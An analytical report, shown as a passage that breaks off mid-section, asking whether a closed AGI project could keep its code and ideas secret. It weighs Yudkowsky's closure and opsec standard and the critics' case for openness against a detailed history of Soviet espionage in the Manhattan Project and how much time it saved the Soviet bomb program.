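# Could a Closed AGI Project Keep Its Secrets? The Evidence from Secret Technology Programs since the Manhattan Project

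## What closure asks of an AGI project, and the argument that it cannot be met

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Several companies are trying to build it, and people who worry about the result have argued for years over how much of their work these companies should share. One camp holds that a responsible AGI project has to be closed, meaning that it can keep its code and key ideas secret, because a careless rival could use them to build something dangerous. Critics point to the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. It had fences, censors and vetted staff, but Soviet spies still got its designs. The critics argue that if the US Army could not keep a secret in wartime, a software company has little chance, and policymakers should stop assuming that it can.

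Closure is an organization's ability and willingness to keep its code, designs and important ideas from outsiders, including by not publishing them. Operational security, or opsec, is the set of measures that stop others from stealing what the organization has chosen to keep secret. A laboratory with good opsec still has no closure if its researchers present everything at conferences. One that publishes nothing but protects its servers poorly is willing to stay closed but unable to. Both closure and opsec matter because they affect lead time, which is how long a rival would need to match the project.

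### Yudkowsky's standard

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) gives the most detailed statement of the requirement in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. He wrote the document in November 2017 for an AI researcher who had asked him what a "good project" would look like, and MIRI published it in May 2022, repeatedly noting its age. His six dimensions are trustworthy command, research closure, strong opsec (operational security), commitment to the common good, an "alignment mindset" (a deep grasp of how hard it is to make an AGI do what its builders intend) and sufficient resources. Yudkowsky said he tends to see projects as either adequate or not, but he supplied grades because the researcher wanted them.

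| Grade | Closure | Opsec |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Everyone accepts that some people want to keep code, architecture and some ideas secret. In principle nobody presses staff to publish discoveries that would obviously make AI more capable. In practice somebody always objects that a similar idea will appear within six months, and staying silent has a moderate personal cost. | "Random people are not allowed to wander through the building." |
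| Improving | Some of the staff understand why code, architecture and lessons learned must not reach the wider field. They form a closed silo with the leadership's approval, and colleagues accept caution about what to share. | "Your little brother cannot steal the IP." The project encrypts its material, and members of the silo sign nondisclosure agreements. |
| Adequate | "Everyone on the project understands and agrees with closure." The project silos any information that not everyone needs. | "Major governments cannot silently and unnoticeably steal the IP without a nonroutine effort." All members pass screening like that for a government clearance. The code runs in a server room cut off from outside networks, not on Amazon's cloud, and cleared guards stand in the room. |
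| Excellent | No such grade | Military-grade or national-security-grade security, which Yudkowsky doubted a project could seek without doing harm |

Yudkowsky grades a project's closure by its weakest part. If a team rated "adequate" merges with one rated only "improving", the combined project is rated "improving", since the closed team is now a silo inside an open organization. He applies the same rule to a project that mixes screened and unscreened staff.

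The wording of the adequate grade for opsec matters a good deal for everything that follows. It is a long way short of "never leaks". A government that mounts an extraordinary operation may succeed, and so may one whose theft the project notices, without the project having failed the test. Yudkowsky's one-line definition of opsec loosens it further, because it concerns the spread of code, or of information sufficient to recreate the code within something like a year. Losing a document that leaves a rival with three years of work would not obviously count. So the bare fact that some famous program leaked does not show that it missed this bar. One has to ask what got out, how much effort it took and whether anyone noticed. (The Manhattan Project does badly on the last of these. British police arrested the physicist Klaus Fuchs, one of the most valuable Soviet sources, only in 1950.)

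The reason for this standard is the scenario Yudkowsky thought most likely, in which the leading project must spend at least a year with an AGI that it cannot yet trust with even the smallest task that would stop others from destroying the world. During that year, anyone with the code could remove the safeguards, favor capability wherever it conflicts with transparency, run the system at full power and cause a catastrophe. Yudkowsky expected disaster by default if the code became public. He thought disaster extremely likely if several intelligence agencies or commercial espionage groups obtained it, since at least one government would misjudge the danger and each would fear the others. He also worried about leaked ideas, and guessed that a rival who learned a careful project's key ideas and architectural lessons could build an uncontrollable AGI sooner and with 10% of the labor.

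Both figures are one person's judgment from 2017, and he did not derive either. The 10% also refers to labor, so a rival that needs a tenth of the work may still need well over a tenth of the time if it has to wait for chips or for a training run to finish.

If a single theft could end the world, a standard that tolerates thefts that are expensive or likely to be noticed looks lax. Yudkowsky probably stopped there because he saw no way to reach the next grade without handing the project to a state. The project can at least react to a theft it notices, though he does not say how. He also did not think anyone had met even the adequate grades. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who put the document online, wrote in a 2022 comment on it that no existing project was anywhere near adequacy on all six dimensions.

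### What there is to hide

A project may try to hide its existence, the fact that the technology is possible, how to build it, or the finished artifact. These secrets differ in how long they last and in how much a rival gains from them.

Hiding a large project's existence from a competent foreign intelligence service is hard, partly because the concealment itself can be noticed. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2022), recounts that Soviet scientists realized in 1940 that the Americans must be working on a bomb when the names of prominent physicists and chemists began to vanish from the journals. Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) makes the general point that an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable. It is easier to keep a project secret from domestic audiences. General Leslie Groves, who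 ran the Manhattan Project, counted seven congressmen who had been officially told about the bomb as it neared completion. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo concludes that the Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union, and he expects the Chinese government to find out about a secret AGI effort too. This is a weak objection to Yudkowsky's standard, which does not require the project's existence to be hidden. Bensinger guessed that an adequate project would mostly want to announce itself loudly, so that good researchers could join it.

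Knowing that a technology can be built is a small piece of information with a large effect. Ord compares the wartime governments to bidders in an auction where everyone pays and only a sufficient bid wins anything. None of them knew whether a bomb would take years or decades, so each risked spending a fortune for nothing. Hiroshima removed the doubt, and the Soviet Union immediately scaled up its program. The historian Steven Shapin (2021), in *Loose Talk*, a review of Alex Wellerstein's history of American nuclear secrecy, likewise calls the possibility of the bomb the biggest secret of all, which the Americans gave away by using the weapon. An AI company similarly reveals that a new capability is possible whenever it releases a product that has it. Closure can delay this only while the company keeps the system to itself.

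The secret people usually have in mind is how to build the technology. Bostrom distinguishes an idea hazard, where a general idea is enough to guide a capable developer, from a data hazard, where the danger lies in specifics such as a blueprint. Shapin adds the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do it. Documents can carry facts and drawings, but much practical skill stays with people and organizations. Winston Churchill made a similar point in November 1945, when he told the House of Commons that the secret worth keeping was the Americans' production methods, which were not a matter of "scientists or diplomats sending over formulas". If he was right, a rival whose spy copies every document still has a lot to learn.

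The comparison between bombs and software is weaker for the finished product. A spy could not smuggle a uranium enrichment plant to Moscow. Wellerstein, as Shapin quotes him, observes that plans are much easier to pass along than thousands of tons of ore, and in 1946 some American officials wanted to control the ore rather than the knowledge. A trained AI model is itself information, made up of code and a file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who copies both has the product, given suitable hardware to run it on. The atomic spies passed on knowledge about bombs but never a working bomb, so their record may understate how much a thief could gain from one successful theft from an AGI project.

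### How secrets get out

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's study of how AI know-how spreads, lists open publication and replication alongside theft and leaks. For this report's purposes, there are five routes by which know-how can spread.

An insider is someone with authorized access who passes material on. Some do it for money, but Ord reports that Soviet recruiters of physicists did better with appeals to the good of the world than with payment, and that some sources were offended to be offered money. Insiders can also be coerced. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner includes planted spies and seduced or threatened employees among the ordinary tools of intelligence agencies.

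Spies can break into a project's systems without help from anyone inside. Aschenbrenner's examples include tampering with computer hardware before it reaches the buyer and slipping malicious code into software updates that large technology companies install. Real operations often combine intrusion with inside help, as when an agency bribes a cleaner to plug a device into a laptop.

Most of nuclear physics got out through publication. The German chemist Otto Hahn published the discovery of fission almost immediately, despite misgivings about the Nazi regime. The physicist Leo Szilard spent 1939 trying to persuade colleagues to keep quiet about the chain reaction, the process that makes a bomb possible. He persuaded Enrico Fermi in New York but not Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris, which published its results in *Nature*. Official releases can also reveal more than intended. In August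 1945 the US government issued the Smyth Report, a public history of the bomb project, and afterwards deleted a sentence that touched on reactor poisoning, a technical problem it had meant to keep secret. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and learned from the deletion that the problem mattered.

Departing staff take what they know with them. Groves commissioned the Smyth Report partly because his scientists were about to leave for universities, and he wanted to make clear what they could discuss and what they could be prosecuted for disclosing. A commenter on Yudkowsky's document pointed out that AI researchers can likewise quit and join or found a competitor, even if a project has adequate closure and excellent opsec.

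Independent rediscovery involves no leak. *Background for "Understanding the diffusion of large language models"*, also by Cottier, calls it multiple discovery, in which two groups separately reach the same result, probably helped by the same earlier work. Once fission was public, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw within about a week that a chain reaction might be possible.

Operational security protects against insiders and intruders, and a project can choose not to publish. Agreements and loyalty somewhat reduce the risk that departing staff will disclose its secrets. But a project can do very little to stop others from rediscovering its results except avoid dropping hints, which limits the lead that any amount of secrecy can give it.

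### The critics' argument

The view that secrecy will fail, and that policy should therefore not depend on it, dates back to the first atomic bombs. In 1945 and 1946 many atomic scientists told American politicians that other countries would have the weapon soon, perhaps within five years, and argued for international control. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949. In 1989 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz generalized the idea. *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness* summarizes him as arguing that secrecy does more harm than good in a long technological contest, so open societies should tend to win.

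The best-known application to AGI came in March 2024 from Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Andreessen was arguing with Vinod Khosla, an early OpenAI investor who had defended the company's decision to publish less. Khosla had compared AGI to the Manhattan Project, and Andreessen asked where, in that case, the clearances, internal surveillance and armed guards were. According to Fortune (2024), he assumed that all American AI labs were "fully penetrated" and that China was getting "nightly downloads" of their research and code. The claim about nightly downloads should be treated only as an assumption. Andreessen concluded that the government must nationalize OpenAI, but he later made clear that this was largely a way of mocking closed development.

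Others have since argued seriously for openness. *Ben Horowitz* (2026), a16z's summary of an appearance by Andreessen's partner, favors open-source AI and presents secrecy at Google and OpenAI as a delusion from the start because they employ so many Chinese nationals. Nationality alone is weak evidence of a leak. Mark Zuckerberg's argument in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026) relies little on espionage. He writes that competitors copy innovations within months, and that the most dangerous course would be for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

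Put together, the argument has five numbered premises, of which the last is really its conclusion:

1. The best-guarded secret programs leaked.
2. What leaked saved rivals a great deal of time.
3. An AGI project would be no easier to guard.
4. So a closed AGI project would lose its lead before the lead had done its work.
5. So nobody should require closure, or distributed development (advanced AI built by many groups) is better.

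Premises 1 and 2 are historical, and one can be true without the other, since a program may leak heavily while its rival gains little. The evidence for premise 1 is also biased toward programs that leaked, because a program that kept its secret perfectly would be unknown. Ord broadly accepts the premise but notes that among the wartime powers, only the Soviet Union spied with much success. It had built its networks over years and could draw on widespread sympathy for communism. He still guesses that spying will keep working for those who choose to use it.

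On premise 3, the critics can point out that companies in peacetime lack the powers an army has over its staff, and that a model is easier to steal than a factory. This leaves open whether a company that took the problem seriously could do much better than the ones Andreessen described.

Most of the disagreement over premise 4 is about three quantities: the project's lead without any leak (*L*), the time a leak saves its rival (*s*), and the time the project needs for its safety work (*W*). The lead is long enough if *L* − *s* is at least *W*. Yudkowsky set *L* at two years for a project with adequate resources and *W* at a year or more, so the project could tolerate leaks that save a rival up to a year, or less if the safety work takes longer. If Zuckerberg is right that rivals catch up within months, *L* is already smaller than *W*, and the plan fails however good the security is. Ord is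 similarly pessimistic, based on the atomic case. Even with security like that of Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, he expects key ideas to escape between two months and two years after each breakthrough, leaving rivals "only just behind". But rivals who have the key ideas can still be years behind, because they also have to build the technology. The Soviet Union received very detailed information on the American implosion bomb in October 1945 and tested its own almost four years later.

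Even if premises 1 to 4 all hold, people draw very different conclusions from them. Ord infers that safety work cannot wait until AGI is close and has to proceed alongside capability work. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) starts from a view much like Andreessen's, that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab, and argues for a properly secured national project. Yudkowsky claimed that an AGI project without closure ends in catastrophe. Evidence that closure is out of reach does not refute that claim. If he is right about the danger, the evidence is a reason not to build AGI under such conditions. A critic who concludes that many groups should build AGI in the open needs a separate argument that wide access is safe. Zuckerberg does offer one, arguing that many competing systems would keep one another in check.

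## How the Soviet Union penetrated the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project's leaders took secrecy seriously. American physicists had already begun withholding papers on uranium fission in 1940, and in 1942 the program's leaders turned its administration over to the Army, largely because they thought the Army could best keep a secret in wartime. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's official account, *Security and the Manhattan Project*, they wanted to hide Allied interest in atomic weapons from the Axis powers, avoid provoking sabotage or a faster German program, and use the bomb with maximum surprise. These aims had little to do with the Soviet Union, which was an ally.

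### The security system

Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". It means giving workers only the information their own tasks require. Project rules put employees in small teams and forbade them to inspect or discuss the work of others. The Army applied the same idea to industry. It divided up plant blueprints so that no one could see much of the whole, told suppliers not to make and assemble an item in the same place, and had plant managers split raw material orders among several sellers. Officials gave workers at one uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, a plausible but false account of what they were making.

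Groves also restricted what the laboratories could tell one another. In June 1943 he agreed on rules with Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, and Arthur Compton, who directed the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where scientists worked on reactors and plutonium. The rules listed which subjects the two laboratories could discuss and who could discuss them. To discuss the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago.

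Inside Los Alamos the rule was much looser. Oppenheimer had persuaded Groves that the scientists designing the bomb needed to discuss the whole problem with one another, and the scientific staff did so at a regular colloquium. Visiting British scientists had the same freedom. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report by Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, quotes a letter in which Oppenheimer wrote that the British mission had "complete access to all information and all reports", even in areas where it did no work.

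Many scientists thought that compartmentalization outside Los Alamos did the project serious harm. Szilard told Congress after the war that it had delayed the uranium bomb by eighteen months, because people who each had half of a key insight could not share what they knew. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after about a month, saying that the policy depressed him. Groves believed that compartmentalization made people more efficient by keeping them on their own jobs. Nobody can check Szilard's figure, but the exception at Los Alamos suggests that Groves accepted the scientists' point where the design problem was hardest.

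The Army checked employees' backgrounds and looked more closely at those who had doubtful records or had recently lived abroad. It also made exceptions, because Groves put finishing the bomb quickly above everything else. One exception was Oppenheimer, who had given money to communist-backed causes until 1942 and whose wife and brother were former communists. In June 1943 an Army counterintelligence officer reported that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the Communist Party. Groves ordered his clearance in July anyway, calling him "absolutely essential to the project".

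Staff also scanned about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for slips, and in June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, uranium or plutonium. Censors read the mail at Los Alamos, a fenced military site far from other towns. The project had its own counterintelligence detachment with eleven branch offices. Its agents worked undercover in laboratories and plants and followed suspects while posing as hotel clerks, painters or gamblers. They also served as bodyguards to the leading scientists and were meant to watch some of them as well.

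### Half a million workers and 1,500 leaks

*How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) uses a once-secret personnel history to show that employment peaked at 125,310. Turnover was very high. At Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, about a fifth of the construction workers left every month. Contractors therefore made around 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, and Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 of these were made before the war ended. Some people may have been hired more than once.

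The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy put the wartime workforce in the United States, Britain and Canada at around 200,000, well below Wellerstein's total, and judged that only a few hundred people could have given the Soviets sweeping information. For estimating a leak rate, the number of people with that knowledge matters more than the size of the workforce.

Counterintelligence agents investigated more than 1,500 leaks of classified information, as well as about 100 suspected cases of espionage and 200 of sabotage. These counts come from the project's official history, which the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* summarizes. Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk. In 1943, for instance, Protestant ministers in the South alarmed security officers by preaching about the energy in uranium-235. Investigators traced the sermons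 to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided it was harmless.

The 1,500 cases are a poor measure of how badly the project leaked. They show that investigators took small slips seriously, but Wellerstein points out in *Why spy?* (2015) that phone tapping and mail reading caught no spy at Los Alamos. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the official history still praised the investigators' "skill and ingenuity".

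### The known spies

Soviet military intelligence (the GRU) and the civilian service later called the KGB both ran spies in the project. Historians have identified six main sources inside the American sites.

| Spy | Position | How contact began | When US or British authorities identified him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist in New York, then Los Alamos | Volunteered by 1942 | 1949, after about seven years |
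| Theodore Hall | Physicist at Los Alamos | Volunteered in October 1944 | Around 1950, after about six years |
| David Greenglass | Machinist at Los Alamos | Recruited by relatives in late 1944 | 1950, after more than five years |
| Oscar Seborer | Electrical technician at Los Alamos | Unknown | 1955, about ten years after his work there |
| George Koval | Radiation-safety technician at Oak Ridge and in Ohio | GRU agent before the war | Years after he had left for Moscow |
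| Clarence Hiskey | Chemist in New York, then Chicago | Working for the GRU by about 1941 | 1944, after about three years |

Fuchs did the most damage. *What's the Context?* (2020), by British government historians, recounts that he was a German communist who fled to Britain in 1933 and received clearance for the British atomic project in 1941. The British knew that Gestapo reports had named him as a communist but could not check the reports. *'What did you do to them Klaus?'* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023) adds that MI5, the British security service, had its own concerns, and that the physicist Rudolf Peierls, who wanted Fuchs for his team, vouched for him. When Fuchs went to the United States with the British mission in late 1943, the British government certified him as trustworthy, and the US Army asked no further questions.

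Klaus Fuchs worked first at Columbia University in New York on gaseous diffusion, a method of enriching uranium, and was one of only three Britons with access to all of that work. In August 1944 he moved to the theoretical division at Los Alamos. His superior there, Hans Bethe, later said that Fuchs "knew everything we did". In an extract that The National Archives published as *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, Fuchs said he had at first meant only to tell the Soviets that the bomb project existed, but they asked for details. He thought the worst thing he did was to give away the principle of the plutonium bomb's design. The National Counterintelligence Center dates his first delivery of Los Alamos material to June 1945.

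After the war Fuchs went to Harwell, the British atomic research center, and kept spying until early 1949. Kassimeris and Price report that Harwell's security officer raised concerns about him in late 1946, and that MI5 watched him for several months in 1947. MI5 found nothing because he had temporarily stopped meeting his handlers. In November 1947 he visited Washington as a British delegate to a conference where the United States, Britain and Canada discussed which atomic information they could declassify.

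Hall had graduated from Harvard at eighteen, and his professors recommended him to the project. He learned its purpose only when he reached Los Alamos. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes's Interview*, Haynes, a historian of Soviet espionage, says Hall went home to New York on leave in the fall of 1944 and worked hard to find a Soviet intelligence officer. Hall's former college roommate, also a communist, made the first trip to collect his information on the plutonium bomb. Decades later, Hall said he had wanted to preserve a balance of power. Wellerstein is wary of that explanation because it came so long afterwards, and suspects that a nineteen-year-old's ego was a large part of the motive.

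Greenglass reached Los Alamos by luck. The Army drafted him and, because he was a machinist, put him in a unit that it then sent there. He had joined the Young Communist League at sixteen. His brother-in-law Julius Rosenberg, who ran a large espionage network in New York, recruited him through his wife, Ruth. Greenglass supplied sketches of the molds for the explosive lenses that squeeze the bomb's core, lists of staff, and a diagram of the bomb with written notes. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy thought him the least useful of the four spies it studied, because he could not supply the mathematics that the Soviets wanted. The Soviets could still use his information to check what Fuchs told them.

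The Army also assigned Seborer, a soldier with training in electrical engineering, to Los Alamos, where he arrived in December 1944. He worked on the circuits that fired the bomb's detonators and helped prepare the first nuclear test. There is no public account of exactly what he passed or why. A New York Times article in January 2020 suggested that he probably knew more than the other Los Alamos spies. But *The Story of Oscar Seborer, Atomic Spy* (Carr, 2020), by the laboratory's historian, argues from classified records that Seborer saw only part of the project and that Fuchs knew far more. *The fourth atomic spy* (Carr and McGehee, 2021) reports that an informant led the FBI to Seborer in 1955, after he had moved to the Soviet Union. Historians confirmed his spying publicly only in 2019.

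Koval came closest to being a professional spy. He was born in the United States, moved to the Soviet Union with his parents in the early 1930s and took an engineering degree in Moscow, where the GRU recruited him. He returned to America under his own name, with a false story to cover his years in the Soviet Union. The Army drafted him and sent him for technical training because of his test scores, and he ended up working on radiation safety at Oak Ridge and later in Ohio. Klehr and Haynes (2023), in *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*, say he mostly reported on plutonium production and on polonium initiators, the parts that start the chain reaction. The GRU brought him back to Moscow after the Army discharged him in 1946. Haynes cautions that much of the Koval story may be unreliable, since few GRU records have become public.

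Hiskey is the one the Army caught in time to remove. According to Klehr and Haynes, a former teacher reported him to the FBI as a communist in 1941, and a professor described him to Army investigators as "an out-and-out Red". He still got a job on the secret work at Columbia, and moved to the Chicago laboratory in October 1943. His controller was Arthur Adams, a GRU officer living in New York under a false Canadian identity. In June 1944, Moscow received a letter from Adams, along with about 1,000 pages of filmed documents and samples of uranium and beryllium. In August, the head of the GRU sent another 3,869 pages of Adams's material to a leader of the Soviet bomb program. Klehr and Haynes think Hiskey was probably the main source, although some of the material may have come from someone else.

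After a tip in 1944, the Army began to worry about Hiskey and saw him meeting Adams. It called him up as a reserve officer and sent him to a base in Canada near the Arctic Circle rather than arrest him, because a trial would have drawn attention to the bomb. An investigator who searched his luggage on the way found seven pages of top-secret notes. Prosecutors considered the case for several years after the war but never charged him with espionage, since the best evidence came from illegal searches and Adams had escaped to the Soviet Union. Hiskey denied spying until his death in 1998.

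Other sources were less central to the project. Russell McNutt, an engineer and friend of Rosenberg's, helped design the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge from an office in New York. The KGB wanted him to move to Tennessee, but he had invested in a summer resort and refused. In London, John Cairncross was private secretary to the minister whose committee supervised the British atomic program. He had access to its reports from 1940 and passed them to the Soviets. Allan Nunn May, a British physicist in Canada who had visited the Chicago laboratory, gave a Soviet officer samples of enriched uranium in 1945. His colleague Bruno Pontecorvo fled to the Soviet Union in 1950, though the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could not say whether he had spied before then.

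### How Venona exposed some of them

Venona was the US Army's program to decode wartime cables between Moscow and Soviet intelligence stations in the United States. The cables referred to agents by cover names, so the codebreakers had to identify them from other details in the messages. In the late 1940s they read about a scientist who had worked at Columbia and then at Los Alamos, which left few candidates. In 1949 MI5 narrowed the list to Fuchs and Peierls, who was innocent, and tapped both men's phones.

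Decoded cables could identify a spy, but the authorities would not reveal them in court. The National Archives notes that the British investigation produced no evidence of espionage, and that Fuchs's conviction in 1950 rested solely on his confession, which an MI5 interrogator obtained over several meetings. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Fuchs then identified his courier, the American chemist Harry Gold, for the FBI from a photograph. Gold confessed after agents found a map of Santa Fe in his home. He also remembered an apartment in Albuquerque where he had collected papers from an Army sergeant, and the FBI soon found that Ruth Greenglass had rented it. Her husband David, the sergeant, named Julius Rosenberg.

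This chain depended on a mistake by the KGB. It had no other courier available in 1945, so it told Gold to see Greenglass on the same trip as Fuchs. Haynes thinks there would never have been a Rosenberg case without that mistake.

Hall used different couriers, so Gold could not incriminate him. By the 1950s the FBI had a good idea of what Hall had done, but he did not confess, and the FBI had no evidence it was willing to use in court. He had also left weapons work, which Wellerstein thinks made it easier to leave him alone. Hall admitted his spying only after the government published the Venona cables in 1995, more than fifty years after he began, and he died without facing charges.

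Venona revealed only part of the Soviet spying. The codebreakers never read an October 1948 message in which Moscow complained that its wartime sources at Los Alamos no longer worked there, and the message became known only in 2009. Several people who appear under cover names in the decoded cables have still not been identified, so the six men in the table are a minimum.

### How the spies got past the screening

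The two most valuable spies, Fuchs and Hall, were volunteers. In early 1942 Moscow sent the KGB's New York station a list of leading American atomic scientists and told it to recruit some, but the KGB never recruited any of them. It also tried to recruit Oppenheimer from 1941 to 1945 and failed. The GRU had Hiskey, but the KGB had almost no success in atomic espionage in the United States until 1944, when Fuchs arrived from Britain and Hall came looking for a contact. Soviet intelligence did recruit Greenglass, as well as Nunn May, whom its officers sought out in Canada. Compartmentalization had kept Greenglass from realizing that he was working on an atomic bomb. The KGB already knew, and he learned it from his wife, who had heard it from Rosenberg's circle.

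Most of these men acted out of belief. Nunn May took $500 and Greenglass $850, but the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded that money may have mattered to Greenglass and was not an important motive for the others. Their beliefs should have made them easier to find, because several had been open about their politics. British or American screeners had been told that Fuchs and Hiskey were communists, and could have discovered Greenglass's membership in the Young Communist League. Fuchs and Pontecorvo later hid their views well and had a reputation for obeying every security rule, so watching their behavior at work would have revealed little.

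Soviet spies got in partly because the Army let Britain vet the scientists it sent. The Army accepted Britain's word on Fuchs, Nunn May and Pontecorvo because Britain was a sovereign partner, and did not ask how the British had checked them. It could not have investigated Fuchs or Pontecorvo thoroughly anyway, since both had spent most of their lives in what were now enemy countries. The British had cleared a significant number of communist scientists whom they would have refused in peacetime. American scientists told the Joint Committee almost unanimously that the bomb would have come materially later without British and Canadian help, so refusing the whole British mission would probably have delayed it.

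The need for talent also led both countries to take known risks, with mixed results. Hiring Hiskey turned out badly, but Oppenheimer, whose file looked at least as worrying, rejected every known Soviet approach and reported one of them to Army security. A rule against hiring anyone with communist friends would have excluded Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, and still missed Koval, whose record had been falsified to hide his years in Moscow.

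The Americans' focus on Germany also contributed to the failure to stop Soviet spies. Haynes says that American counterintelligence ranked German espionage first, Japanese and Italian next, and Soviet fourth. The Joint Committee argued that keeping the project's very existence from the Axis had spread security staff thinly over hundreds of thousands of workers, when they should have been screening the few hundred who knew the important secrets. But this focus explains only part of the failure, because the Army and the FBI knew by February 1943 that Soviet agents were collecting information from the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley, California.

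The FBI and the Army caught a number of suspects at Berkeley and in Chicago, nearly always by following Soviet officers and American Communist officials to the scientists they met. The FBI had bugged a Communist Party organizer's house when Joseph Weinberg, a young Berkeley physicist, came to offer his help. FBI and Army teams both followed Martin Kamen, another Berkeley scientist, to lunch with a Soviet diplomat. The project dismissed both men, although nobody ever showed that Kamen had passed anything secret. This method failed at Los Alamos because the spies there gave their papers to couriers such as Harry Gold, a chemist whom nobody was watching, and so never had to meet a Soviet official near the laboratory.

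### What stayed secret, and from whom

Secrecy worked much better against everyone else. In early 1944 the committee overseeing the project reported "suspicious indications" but no discovered Axis espionage, and historians have since found no successful German penetration. Investigators also found no definite case of enemy sabotage during the war. This is good evidence that the project met its original aim, but weaker evidence that its defenses were strong, because German spying in the United States was remarkably inept. The FBI turned the radio operator who sent German agents' messages home into a double agent, which let it control what he sent to Berlin. The Soviets, by contrast, had networks and sympathizers in place.

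Most Americans learned of the project on August 6, 1945, when President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* says they were astounded that a secret program had grown as large as the American automobile industry. The press had nearly exposed it. In late 1943 a Washington Post columnist mentioned a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington State, and Tennessee newspapers quoted the head of the state's draft service on secret work at Oak Ridge on a weapon that might end the war. Censors had the stories withdrawn before they spread widely. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, another report gave the name and location of a secret city and identified Oppenheimer as its director.

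Few members of Congress knew they were funding the bomb. The Army drew on general engineering funds until early 1944, when it expected to need at least $600 million for the next year. Officials then briefed three leaders of the House and four senators, who got the money approved without telling their colleagues what it was for. These were the seven whom Groves counted. Albert Engel, a congressman from Michigan, had heard rumors of waste and threatened to object to the funding, so in May 1945 the Army took him and four others on a tour of Oak Ridge. By then, about a dozen of the more than 500 members of Congress had been told about the project, and the Soviet Union had had sources inside it for years.

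### The project against the "adequate" bar

Yudkowsky grades a project's opsec "adequate" only if its secrets are not routinely stolen without the project noticing. The Manhattan Project did not notice the theft that mattered most. The earliest date the National Counterintelligence Center gives for official knowledge of espionage at Los Alamos is late summer 1945, after the war ended, and the authorities did not identify Fuchs for another four years.

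It is more debatable whether the Soviet effort was routine. Moscow had made the bomb a leading priority for its American station, and the GRU's work with Adams and Koval took years of preparation. But Moscow got its best material from two volunteers through a few couriers, one of whom was so overworked that he missed meetings with Fuchs. That looks closer to ordinary spying than to the extraordinary operation Yudkowsky's wording allows for. The project also did not meet his demand that every member be properly screened, because the Army had simply accepted the British mission. Only the physical barriers met his standard, since none of the known spies had to break in.

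So the project earns Yudkowsky's "improving" grade against the Soviet Union. It did better at Chicago and Berkeley, where it noticed and removed several suspects, but the grade depends on its weakest part, which was the laboratory that designed the bomb. Germany never tested the defenses seriously enough to justify a separate grade.

The only argument for a higher mark is his looser definition of opsec, which concerns information that would let a rival recreate the work within about a year. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb more than four years after Fuchs's first delivery from Los Alamos, largely because it still had to produce the plutonium.

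## How much time the stolen bomb designs saved

The critics' second premise is that what leaked saved rivals a great deal of time. According to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of the Stanford historian David Holloway's book of the same name, a spy in London confirmed to Soviet intelligence in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build an atomic bomb. The Soviet Union tested its own almost eight years later, on August 29, 1949. Judging the premise requires an estimate of when that test would have happened without spying.

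### From the first report to the first test

In October 1941 Moscow received the report of the MAUD Committee, a group of physicists who had told the British government that about 25 pounds of enriched uranium would make a bomb. According to *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018), nobody in Moscow acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police and foreign intelligence, suspected a trap because the material from his British agents seemed too good. Stalin ordered a small research project only in September 1942. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who took charge of it, read the MAUD report late that year and concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought.

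The project stayed small for the rest of the war. Holloway estimates that it had at most about 1,000 people in early 1945. In May, Beria and Kurchatov asked for only 400 more for Kurchatov's laboratory. Stalin turned the project into a crash program on August 20, 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. By 1951 it employed more than 600,000 people, most of them in mining and construction. So for nearly four years before the crash program, the spies reported to leaders who doubted them and a laboratory too small to use much of what they sent.

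*Trinity at Dubna* (Reed and Kramish 1996), an account of a reunion of Soviet bomb veterans, gives the later dates. Kurchatov's team achieved its first chain reaction, in an experimental reactor, on December 25, 1946. A much larger reactor for making plutonium started up at Mayak, in the southern Urals, on June 10, 1948. The chemical plant there received its first irradiated fuel that December, and by the end of June 1949 it had extracted enough plutonium for one bomb. Assembly tests began on August 18, eleven days before the explosion.

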